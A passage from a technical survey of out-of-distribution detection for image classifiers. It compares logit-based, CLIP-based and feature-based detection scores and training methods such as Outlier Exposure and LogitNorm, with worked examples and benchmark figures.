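- With many classes, small logits add up. If an image gets a logit of 4 for each of a thousand classes, its energy is −10.9, lower than that of an image with a single clear match at 10. The maximum logit avoids this problem.
- Some unfamiliar images get large logits. On random black-and-white noise, the maximum logit reached an AUROC of 79% with the ImageNet classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues, compared with 89% for softmax.
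- Typical logit sizes differ between the known classes, as Guarrera and colleagues found on CIFAR networks, so a single threshold raises more false alarms for the classes with small logits.

A high temperature doesn't help the energy score. As $T$ grows, $-E$ approaches the average logit plus a constant, so the score loses the information in the top logit. Liu and colleagues found that $T = 1$ worked better than higher values and recommended it as a default that needs no tuning.

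### The same scores in recent tests

The original figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) reran the older scores on several networks as baselines for a new method. The table shows some of their results next to those of Liu and colleagues. Each cell gives the missed detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate, then the AUROC, both averaged over several OOD datasets.

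| Known classes and network | Softmax | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet (Liu and colleagues) | 51.0% / 90.9% | 35.7% / 91.1% | 33.0% / 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet (Liu and colleagues) | 80.4% / 75.5% | 74.6% / 77.4% | 73.6% / 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Hassan and colleagues) | 58.3% / 91.3% | 29.0% / 95.2% | 35.5% / 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (Hassan and colleagues) | 79.9% / 76.7% | 66.1% / 84.8% | 70.2% / 83.5% |
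| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Hassan and colleagues) | 64.8% / 82.8% | 56.5% / 85.4% | 57.5% / 87.1% |

Softmax performs worst in every row. Whether ODIN or energy performs better depends on the network and, on ImageNet, also on the measure. All three scores miss more than half of the OOD images on ImageNet.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combined the maximum logit with several of the next-largest logits, choosing how many for each network. This reduced the missed detection rate on ImageNet by 6.73% compared with the maximum logit alone.

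### Class names in place of an output layer

CLIP was trained on 400 million images paired with text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which learned to produce similar vectors for matching pairs. To build a classifier for zebra, impala and buffalo, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "this is a photo of a zebra", encodes the sentences, and assigns each photograph to the class whose sentence has the most similar vector. The similarities $s_i$, the cosines of the angles between the vectors, serve as logits. A new list of classes requires no further training, so researchers call this zero-shot classification.

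Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, applied the softmax score to these similarities and called the result maximum concept matching (MCM):

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = -\max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \quad \tau = 1$$

With ImageNet's thousand classes, MCM missed 42.7% of OOD images on average, while the maximum similarity without softmax missed 69.1%. This looks like the reverse of what Hendrycks and colleagues found, since softmax does better here with many classes.

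The temperature explains much of the difference. Cosine similarities in CLIP are typically around 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for others, so $\tau = 1$ is a very high temperature. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that MCM therefore measures almost exactly how far the largest similarity is above the average. This is the same approximation as in ODIN, so MCM is in effect ODIN's temperature step applied to CLIP. At this temperature, similar classes no longer lower the score much by splitting the probability between them.

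Subtracting the average helps because some images are closer than others to all the class names at once. Suppose a zebra image has similarities of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.19, and an OOD image has 0.29, 0.27 and 0.27. The OOD image has the higher maximum similarity, so that score wrongly ranks it as more familiar. MCM ranks the two correctly, with top probabilities of 0.352 for the zebra and 0.338 for the OOD image.

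On other datasets, the subtraction removes the useful information. De la Jara and colleagues call the maximum similarity "level" and its distance from the average "sharpness". For a list of 200 bird species, level separated known from OOD images almost perfectly, missing about 2%, compared with 23% for MCM. On satellite images and line drawings, even known images match no class name much better than average, and MCM came close to chance. On ImageNet, however, level fell further behind MCM as De la Jara and colleagues added classes.

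The energy score performs worst. At $T = 1$ it reduces to the average similarity, for the same reason that high temperatures hurt it on ordinary classifiers. Its AUROC on ImageNet was 42.7%, worse than chance.

### Adding negative labels

The text encoder can also represent things that are not on the list of classes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, use this in a method called NegLabel. It takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and measures how similar each word's vector is to those of the class names. It then keeps the 10,000 words that are furthest away, judging each word by its closest class names but allowing for a few exceptions. With $\tilde{s}_j$ for an image's similarities to these $M$ negative labels, the score is the share of the softmax that falls on them:

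$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{s}_j/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{s}_j/\tau}}$$

Because the score sums over all the class names, an image isn't penalized for confusion between two known classes. In terms of the theory, the list of words is an explicit guess about what OOD images will show.

Jiang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why so many negative labels help. It assumes that each label matches an image independently. If each label matches 1% of known images and 1.2% of OOD images, counting matches gives an AUROC of about 55% with 100 labels and about 91% with 10,000. Real labels are far from independent (an image that matches "harbour" will probably match "jetty"), so the benefit must level off sooner than the model predicts.

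On the ImageNet tests that Ming and colleagues used, NegLabel reached an AUROC of 94.2% and missed 25.4% of OOD images, compared with 90.8% and 42.7% for MCM with the same size of CLIP model. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a run of NegLabel with a larger CLIP model and larger images, where the results were only slightly better, at 94.8% and 23.8%. The share of OOD images missed in that run ranged from 1.1% for photographs of plants and animals to 40.5% for textures.

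Most newer work changes how the negative labels are chosen. *TINS* (2026) starts with words that are far from typical images of each class, rather than far from the class names, and then learns negative concepts while the detector is in use. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multimodal language model, which can take images as well as text. In far-OOD tests on ImageNet, it lowered missed detections by less than one percentage point compared with an earlier method that uses a language model to generate outlier classes.

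Near-OOD images remain difficult. With ImageNet as the known classes, the selection method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached an AUROC of 96.7% on textures, but 84.2% on NINCO, a collection of objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. It missed 60.9% of the NINCO images. NegLabel's design makes near-OOD images hard to detect because it discards words that resemble the class names. For a classifier of African mammals, one of the first words NegLabel discards could be "aardvark".

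The wider audit by De la Jara and colleagues covers 17 sets of known classes and uses two image-text models besides CLIP for part of the comparison. Each of the seven detectors missed more than 80% of OOD images on at least one set. NegLabel beat MCM by 13.1 percentage points on ImageNet but trailed it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points on MNIST. The words NegLabel selected each time overlapped by about 90%, so a vocabulary that works for ImageNet can fail on handwritten digits.

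As a remedy, De la Jara and colleagues compare an image's original score, level and sharpness with those of known images and judge it by whichever is most unusual. This lowered MCM's average missed detection rate on five tests from 42.6% to 30.5%, whereas using random noise in place of level and sharpness raised it to 54.1%. They had developed the rule on smaller versions of the same tests, but it also improved 61 of 65 combinations of detector and dataset in the wider audit.

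### Has CLIP already seen the unknown classes?

CLIP's 400 million training pairs very likely include pictures of aardvarks with captions that name them. So it seems odd to say that CLIP detects an aardvark as unknown, and unfair to compare it with a network trained only on the known classes.

Ming and colleagues define OOD relative to the classes of the task, not the pretraining data. This is the right definition for a camera-trap team, which needs to flag an unlisted aardvark whether or not the encoder saw one in pretraining. Lu and colleagues discuss large pretrained models in a separate part of their survey, partly because the definition of OOD for these models is still evolving.

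The benchmark results show that CLIP can separate listed concepts from other concepts that are common on the web. They provide little evidence about how well it would detect an object that is missing from the web, such as a new kind of manufacturing defect, and performance there could be much worse. Testing this directly would require OOD images of things that appear nowhere in the pretraining data. The results also don't contradict the impossibility theorems, which assume that the algorithm learns from ID data alone.

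The most informative check on fairness keeps the encoder fixed. Ming and colleagues trained an ordinary output layer on the frozen features of the larger CLIP model. On ImageNet, the softmax score from this layer missed 53.7% of OOD images, while MCM, which uses class names and the same pretraining, missed 38.2%. The energy score from the trained layer missed only 29.4%, which contradicts the paper's presentation of MCM as outperforming methods that require training. This result also suggests that much of CLIP's advantage comes from its features and not from the use of class names.

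### What freezing the classifier isolates

A frozen-classifier experiment gives clean evidence about a formula on one network, for example that the softmax discards useful information about logit size in a particular ResNet. The same formula may not work best on another network, because training determines what the logits contain. ODIN and energy rank differently in different rows of the table above, and in the audit by De la Jara and colleagues the best detector changed with the image-text model on 7 of 13 tasks. A team that wants to add a score to its own classifier should therefore compare several on that classifier and treat rankings from standardised benchmarks, which later sections cover, as a starting point at best.

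The experiment also can't show how well a detector could do with access to more of the network than the logits. On a frozen ResNet-50, the energy score missed 57.5% of OOD images. Hassan and colleagues reduced that to 17.0% on the same network by capping unusually large feature values and scaling the energy score by statistics from inside the network.

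## Experiments on unchanged classifiers: scores from internal features

Logits are weighted sums of the features plus a constant bias, so they can lose information. Suppose a network has three features, and its zebra and buffalo logits use only the first two. Images with features (5, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 4) then have the same logits, so any score computed from the logits is the same for both. But if the third feature is close to zero for every training image, the second image is clearly unusual.

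A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reduces 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in its feature space have no effect on the logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested in *ViM* whether these directions are useful. On BiT, a convolutional network similar to ResNet, they scored images by the angle between the feature vector and the directions that do affect the logits. With ImageNet as the known classes, this angle alone detected textures with an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 86.9% for the best score based on logits or softmax.

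The argument doesn't apply directly to vision transformers. The common ViT-B/16 has 768 features, fewer than the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its logits generally determine its features. Distances in feature space can still help, because they depend on where the training images lie in that space, which the softmax and energy formulas don't use.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's features lie from the nearest class, relative to how much the training images vary. Their method has three steps:

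1. Compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$.
2. Subtract the class average from each training image's features and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the differences. It records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. All classes share one matrix.
3. Score a new image with features $f$ by its squared distance to the closest class:

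$$S(x) = \min_c\, (f - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu_c)$$

Suppose one feature responds to stripes and another to a mane. Both get stronger when a zebra fills more of the frame, so they are correlated. If each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, an image whose features differ from the zebra averages by $a$ and $b$ has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $(a^2 + b^2 - 1.8ab)/0.19$.

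| Image | $(a, b)$ | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra close to the camera | (2, 2) | 8 | 4.2 |
| Unfamiliar striped animal without a mane | (1, −1) | 2 | 20 |

Euclidean distance would flag the zebra first. The Mahalanobis distance ranks the two correctly because strong stripes with a weak mane are rare among zebras, even though neither value is extreme by itself.

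Lee and colleagues justify the method by noting that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. Better evidence is that assigning images to the class whose average features were nearest by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier.

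The strong original results depended on two additions to the distance. With a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on images of house numbers, the distance alone missed 45.5% of OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 67.5% for softmax and 13.5% for ODIN. Lee and colleagues cut the miss rate to 3.6% by also making a small change to the image, as in ODIN, and using a weighted sum of distances from several layers.

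To choose the layer weights and the size of the change, they used 1,000 images from each pair of known and OOD datasets, so the detector had learned from the kind of images it would be tested on. They also tried tuning it on adversarial images instead, which are known images altered to fool the classifier. Most CIFAR-10 results held up, but for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on photographs of scenes, the share of scenes missed rose from 9.1% to 43.4% and AUROC fell from 98.2% to 82.3%, which was still above softmax's 75.8%.

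Including features from earlier layers can also make detection worse. On BiT, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 86.6% with the last layer's features and 56% when they included earlier layers. This drop may partly explain the weak Mahalanobis results on common test sets.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance is $\sum_d l_d^2/\lambda_d$, with one term for each independent direction $d$ in which the features vary. Here $l_d$ is the image's offset from the class average along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance in that direction. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined these terms for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two datasets.

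The remaining directions add noise. If 500 of them carry no information and the features are Gaussian, they add an average of 500 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 32. An informative direction that adds 9 for an OOD image and 1 for a known one has little effect on that total.

Ren and colleagues therefore subtract a second distance:

$$\text{RMD}_c(x) = \text{MD}_c(x) - \text{MD}_0(x)$$

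Here $\text{MD}_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, and $\text{MD}_0$ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. The score is the smallest $\text{RMD}_c$. In directions where the classes don't differ, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly the same, so their terms nearly cancel. In directions that distinguish the classes, the overall Gaussian is much wider, so $\text{MD}_0$ subtracts little. The method in effect uses the overall Gaussian as an estimate of $p_{\text{out}}$ in the ideal likelihood ratio.

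The relative distance raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 74.9% to 81.0%, slightly above the 80.1% of softmax. On genomic sequences, the relative distance reached 69.0%, the plain distance 53.1% and softmax 66.5%. The advantage can vanish in networks that are pretrained at large scale and then fine-tuned on the known classes. With such a ViT, the plain distance scored 94.4% on the CIFAR-100 task and the relative distance 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions.

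### Nearest neighbours

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) dropped the Gaussian assumption after a statistical test rejected it for each class's features. Their detector divides every feature vector by its length, stores the resulting vectors for the training images, and scores a new image by the distance to its $k$-th nearest stored vector, which is large when few training images lie nearby.

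Dividing each feature vector by its length is essential because known images tend to have longer vectors than OOD images, which can place known images far from one another. Suppose a known image of a zebra has a feature vector of length 20 that points in the same direction as a training vector of length 12. The distance between them is 8. An OOD vector of length 6 that points 30 degrees away from the training vector is only 7.4 from it, so the raw distance makes the zebra look more like an OOD image. After division by length, the distances are 0 for the zebra and 0.52 for the OOD image. In an ImageNet experiment, the detector missed about 99% of OOD images without this step and 38.5% with it.

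The 38.5% figure came from a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 54.7% of OOD images, compared with 58.4% for the energy score, but its AUROC was lower (84.4% against 86.2%). These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between test sets. The nearest-neighbour detector missed 10.9% of texture images, compared with 53.7% for the energy score, but did worse than the energy score on photographs of plants and scenes.

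The comparison between nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis depends on details of the set-up. Using a ViT-B/16, Sun and colleagues found that Mahalanobis missed 17.6% of images of wild species from iNaturalist and 70.5% of texture images, while nearest neighbours missed 7.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues used the same architecture with separately obtained weights and found that Mahalanobis missed only 2.1% and 25.2%.

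The number of neighbours also makes the score sensitive to class sizes. Sun and colleagues used $k = 1{,}000$ on ImageNet, which has about a thousand images per class. If a species has only 50 training photographs, the thousandth neighbour of any photograph of it must belong to another species, so even typical photographs may look far from the training data. If that species became common after deployment, false alarms would increase. These experiments cannot measure the effect because class sizes are equal in CIFAR and nearly equal in ImageNet.

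### ViM: adding the missing information to the logits

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines a feature score with the energy score. It works in four steps:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the bias disappears from the logits.
2. Find the subspace in which the training features vary most. For networks with more than 1,500 features, Wang and colleagues keep 1,000 dimensions.
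3. Measure the part of a new image's feature vector that lies outside this subspace. Its length is the residual $\rho(x)$.
4. Multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that its average over training images equals their average maximum logit. Treat the result as the logit of an extra "unknown" class, and use that class's softmax probability as the score.

Ranking images by this probability is the same as ranking them by

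$$\alpha\,\rho(x) - \log\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j}$$

The second term is the energy score at $T = 1$. On BiT, the average residual was 8.16 for textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist photographs. If $\alpha$ were 2 and an image from each set had an energy of −10, the logits alone could not separate the two images, but the probability of the unknown class would be 99.8% for the texture and 33% for the iNaturalist photograph.

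With ImageNet as the known classes and BiT as the classifier, the average AUROC over four OOD sets was 78.5% for energy, 84.1% for the residual and 90.9% for ViM. On iNaturalist, where residuals are small, ViM ranked third. On a ViT pretrained on a larger photo collection, ViM reached 96.2%, compared with 96.0% for Mahalanobis and 94.9% for energy. ViM needs no OOD images for tuning, and its results changed little over a wide range of subspace dimensions.

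### Editing the activations before scoring

Another approach keeps the energy score but alters the activations that make up the feature vector. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that OOD images often produce a few unusually large activations, whereas known images activate the features more evenly. They therefore cap every activation at a constant $c$:

$$\bar{h}_j = \min(h_j, c)$$

Suppose a logit is the sum of four activations. A known image with activations of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 gets a logit of 3.0, and an OOD image with activations of 3.5, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 gets 3.8. Capping each activation at 1 leaves the first logit unchanged and cuts the second to 1.3.

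On a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the known classes, ReAct reduced the missed detection rate of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network, the rate fell only from 35.6% to 32.9%. Sun, Guo and Li chose the cap using images of random noise, so they did not need realistic OOD images, and set it at the 90th percentile of the activations on known images. A cap at the 65th percentile raised the missed detection rate to 74.6%, worse than with no cap.

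ASH, which Djurisic and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits the other end of the range. For each image, it sets the smallest activations to zero and multiplies the rest by $e^r$, where

$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the activations above the } p\text{-th percentile}}$$

It worked well, but its inventors could not explain why. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, separated the two operations and found that multiplication helps but pruning hurts. Their method, SCALE, multiplies all activations by $e^r$ and removes none.

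Their explanation starts from the shape of the activations. They model the values within one image as draws from a Gaussian, with negative values set to zero by the network's ReLU function. Known images have a higher mean relative to the spread. Their activations are therefore more even, and the largest ones make up a smaller share of the total, which makes $r$ larger. Two invented images with the same total show the effect, with the top two of five activations counted as large:

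| | Activations | $r$ | Factor $e^r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known image | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 | 10/5.5 = 1.82 | 6.2 |
| OOD image | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 10/9 = 1.11 | 3.0 |

If both images had a maximum logit of 5, with no bias term, scaling would raise it to about 31 for the known image and 15 for the OOD image. Pruning removes 4.5 from the known image's total and only 1 from the OOD image's, so it lowers the known image's logits more and narrows the gap.

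Xu and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the known classes. Each detection cell gives the missed detection rate, then the AUROC.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 68.6% / 75.9% | 38.4% / 89.5% | 76.18% |
| ReAct | 66.8% / 77.4% | 26.3% / 93.7% | 75.58% |
| ASH | 62.0% / 79.6% | 16.9% / 96.5% | 75.51% |
| SCALE | 59.8% / 81.4% | 16.5% / 96.5% | 76.18% |

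They set $p$ to 85 using separate OOD validation images, which is a milder form of tuning than using images from the test datasets. The accuracy loss from ReAct and ASH is avoidable, since a system can use the edited activations for detection and the original ones for classification.

### Why the edits depend on the network

ReAct, ASH and SCALE rely on a particular pattern of activations and don't help on a network that lacks it. On RepVGG, another convolutional network, Wang and colleagues found that ReAct lowered the energy score's average AUROC from 76.4% to 49.1%, which is no better than chance. On BiT and ViT, they had to move ReAct's activation cap to the 99th percentile to get good results.

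Transformers are a particular problem for SCALE. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested it on a ResNet-50 and two transformers, with ImageNet as the known classes. SCALE missed 69.6% of OOD images on average and ASH missed 75.9%, while the plain softmax score missed 59.6%. They point out that in transformers, known images do not necessarily have higher average activations than OOD images. The final features of a transformer can also be negative, so a ratio of sums no longer measures how evenly the activations are spread.

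Whether SCALE beats softmax depends on more than architecture. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Hassan and colleagues measured a missed detection rate of 21.1% for SCALE and 58.3% for softmax. Pasarkar and Dieng used the same architecture and the same known classes, and got 71.8% for SCALE and 37.0% for softmax. The OOD sets and tuning procedures differed, but both tests included house numbers and textures. Differences in training probably explain part of the reversal, so a good result for SCALE on one ResNet is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

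### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Several newer scores still use distance to a class but rely more on the feature vector's direction than on its length. Pasarkar and Dieng describe one by Mueller and Hein (2025), Mahalanobis++, which divides feature vectors by their length before fitting the Gaussians. This makes the distance more reliable across architectures, for much the same reason that it helps nearest neighbours.

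NCI, a 2025 method by Liu and Qin, builds on neural collapse. In neural collapse, which often occurs late in training, the features of each class bunch tightly around their average, and that average lines up with the final layer's weights for the class. NCI scores an image by how well its features line up with the weights of the predicted class and by the length of its feature vector. It doesn't need a large store of training features, but it may work less well on networks that haven't collapsed.

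The Vendi Novelty Score (VNS) of Pasarkar and Dieng starts from the Vendi Score, a measure of how diverse a set of items is. An image counts as novel if adding it to a class would make the class more diverse. Computing this exactly is expensive, so the method keeps only the main direction $u_c$ of each class's normalised features. Let $\alpha_c(x)$ be the squared cosine between an image's features and $u_c$, and let $\lambda_c$ be the average of this quantity over the class's training images. For a large class, the published formula, rescaled for class size, then simplifies to approximately

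$$2\left(1 - \frac{\alpha_c(x)}{\lambda_c}\right)$$

If the class average is 0.8, an image with a squared cosine of 0.85 scores about −0.1 and one with 0.4 scores 1. VNS adds up these scores over the classes with the highest predicted probabilities, giving more weight to the more probable ones, and can subtract a similar term for the whole training set. The fast version mostly measures how closely the direction of an image's features matches that of its likely classes.

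The results below are averages over the same three ImageNet networks. Pasarkar and Dieng chose all settings with random noise images.

| Score | Missed detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 59.6% | 81.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 53.3% | 79.1% |
| NCI | 48.0% | 85.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis with normalised features | 45.1% | 86.8% |
| VNS | 39.0% | 88.5% |

Much of VNS's lead over Mahalanobis comes from combining features with predicted probabilities. When Pasarkar and Dieng gave the normalised relative Mahalanobis score the same probability weights, its average AUROC rose to 88.3%. VNS missed 76.1% of images in the hardest near-OOD set.

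Catalyst, the method of Hassan and colleagues from the end of the previous section, uses the activations from which a convolutional network computes its final features. Each channel is a small grid of activations, which the network averages into one number. A grid with a single sharp peak can have the same average as a flat one. Catalyst takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each channel, caps it as ReAct does, sums the results over all channels and multiplies the energy score by the total.

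On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Catalyst combined with ReAct missed 13.2% of OOD images using the maximum and 19.9% using the mean, so the information lost in averaging was useful. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the mean did slightly better than the maximum, missing 17.0% against 17.6%, while SCALE missed 21.9%. Because the network already computes the mean, the gain over SCALE must come mostly from the scaling. Hassan and colleagues found only marginal gains on near-OOD images and have not yet extended the method to transformers.

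### Memory and time

Activation edits need almost no storage, while distance scores need some record of the training features. The sizes below are for a ResNet-50 with ImageNet's thousand classes and 1.28 million training images, at four bytes per number.

| Score | Stored data | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, SCALE, Catalyst | a cap or a percentile | negligible |
| VNS | one direction per class | 8 MB |
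| ViM | directions outside the main subspace | 9 MB |
| Mahalanobis | class averages and one covariance matrix | 25 MB |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus a second matrix | 42 MB |
| Nearest neighbours | features of every training image | 10.5 GB |

Nearest-neighbour detection can work with far less data. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, the missed detection rate stayed at about 54%. The time per image, including running the network, fell from 10.3 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for the energy score. VNS also worked as well with 1% of the training data as with all of it.

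In Pasarkar and Dieng's timings on a ResNet-50, the normalised relative version of Mahalanobis distance took 64.7 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.8 for VNS and 0.6 for NCI. Most of this time is avoidable. Computing the distance to each class separately takes about 4.2 billion multiplications per image, roughly as many as the network itself. Because all the classes share one covariance matrix, a program can instead transform the features once and take ordinary Euclidean distances to 1,000 class averages transformed in advance. This gives exactly the same scores with about 6 million multiplications.

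## Experiments that train the classifier for detection

If a classifier's features have lost distinctions between images, retraining it can restore those distinctions. The methods in this section still use a classifier but train it differently, either by adding outliers to the training data or by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

### Outlier Exposure

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Outlier Exposure adds a second term for images from an auxiliary set of outliers:

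$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x')\right]$$

The second term is smallest when each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of $1/K$. With three classes, an outlier with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% contributes 3.08 before weighting, compared with 1.10 for an even split. The gradient with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - 1/K$, so training lowers the logit of any class that gets more than its even share. (For known classes of unequal size, the target could be the class proportions instead, which a later section discusses.)

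Hendrycks and colleagues first trained each image classifier normally and then, in most cases, fine-tuned it for ten epochs (passes through the training data). They chose a $\lambda$ of 0.5 for images to keep the effect on classification accuracy negligible. For the CIFAR classifiers, they took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web, and removed any that also appear in CIFAR. They used none of the test OOD sets for training or tuning.

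| Known classes | False alarm rate at 95% detection, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% → 9.5% | 89.3% → 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% → 38.5% | 73.1% → 87.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% → 14.0% | 64.9% → 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% → 28.2% | 66.5% → 90.6% |

The method also works on text. Fine-tuning a newsgroup classifier on sentences from Wikipedia raised its AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7%.

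### Which outliers help

In theory, the gains should shrink as the test images become less like the training outliers. In the original experiments, though, fine-tuning a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers made it much better at detecting emojis. Its false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the training outliers need not be close to the test outliers. But house numbers are a narrow kind of image, and photographs and emojis may differ from them in similar ways.

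Later results depend more on the test set. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) list scores from the standardised OpenOOD benchmark. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, Outlier Exposure cut the missed detection rate from 54.8% to 30.7% on near-OOD images, but only from 58.7% to 54.8% on far-OOD images. With 200 ImageNet classes as the known classes, it lowered the far-OOD AUROC from 90.1% to 89.0%. They warn that the method's results are biased towards the outliers seen in training. The theory predicts this pattern if the training outliers resemble the near-OOD sets more than the far-OOD sets.

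The variety of the outliers used in training also matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, the average AUPR was 78.5%. Thirty classes raised it to 85.1%, and further classes added little. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset worked almost as well as the larger sample they normally used.

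The network learns little from outliers that are too easy to recognise. Known images with added noise didn't help, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern. In the text experiments, outliers worked much better after preprocessing made them look more like the known text, presumably because the network could no longer rely on superficial cues. Concentrating on the hardest outliers improved detection of the hardest test images but made detection of random noise slightly worse.

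### Fine-tuning with an energy margin

Outlier Exposure acts on the softmax probabilities. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the energy score $E(x)$ directly, adding two penalties to the cross-entropy loss:

$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\left[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\left[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\right]\right)$$

The first penalises known images with energy above $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises outliers with energy below $m_{\text{out}}$. If $m_{\text{in}}$ is −23 and $m_{\text{out}}$ is −5, a known image with an energy of −11 incurs a penalty of 144 and an outlier at −7 incurs 4, before weighting by $\lambda = 0.1$. Training therefore pushes the two energies apart. (The paper prints the candidate values for the two margins the other way round. This must be a slip, because known images and outliers could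 then have the same energy without any penalty.)

The margins also constrain the overall level of the energy, which cross-entropy alone leaves free.

On CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning missed 3.3% of OOD images on average, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure and 33.0% for the energy score without fine-tuning. AUROC changed much less, from 98.3% with Outlier Exposure to 98.9% with energy fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used the same outliers and training schedule for both methods, so the comparison is fairly clean. However, the two networks differed in detection score as well as training loss, because Outlier Exposure used the softmax score and energy fine-tuning used the energy score.

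### Why cross-entropy inflates logits

Other methods change the training without using any real outliers. One of them, LogitNorm, targets a side effect of cross-entropy. For an image of class $y$, the loss can be written as

$$-\log p_y = \log\left(1 + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{-(\ell_y-\ell_j)}\right)$$

If the network already classifies the image correctly, $\ell_y$ is larger than every other logit. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 widens every gap and lowers the loss, even though the ranking of the classes stays the same:

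| Logits (correct class first) | Probability of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 0.408 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 0.143 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so larger logits can always reduce it further. A network can produce larger logits by increasing its weights, which tends to enlarge the logits of unfamiliar images too.

LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, divides the logits by their length during training and then by a fixed temperature $\tau$:

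$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\ell_y/(\tau\lVert\ell\rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/(\tau\lVert\ell\rVert)}}$$

All three rows of the table now have the same loss, so training can lower the loss only by changing the logits relative to one another. In the scores that Denipitiyage and colleagues list, LogitNorm did better than an ordinary classifier with the softmax score in every far-OOD test. On near-OOD images, it helped only for CIFAR-10, where the AUROC rose from 88.0% to 92.3%. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 80.3% to 78.5%.

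### Rotation prediction and synthetic outliers

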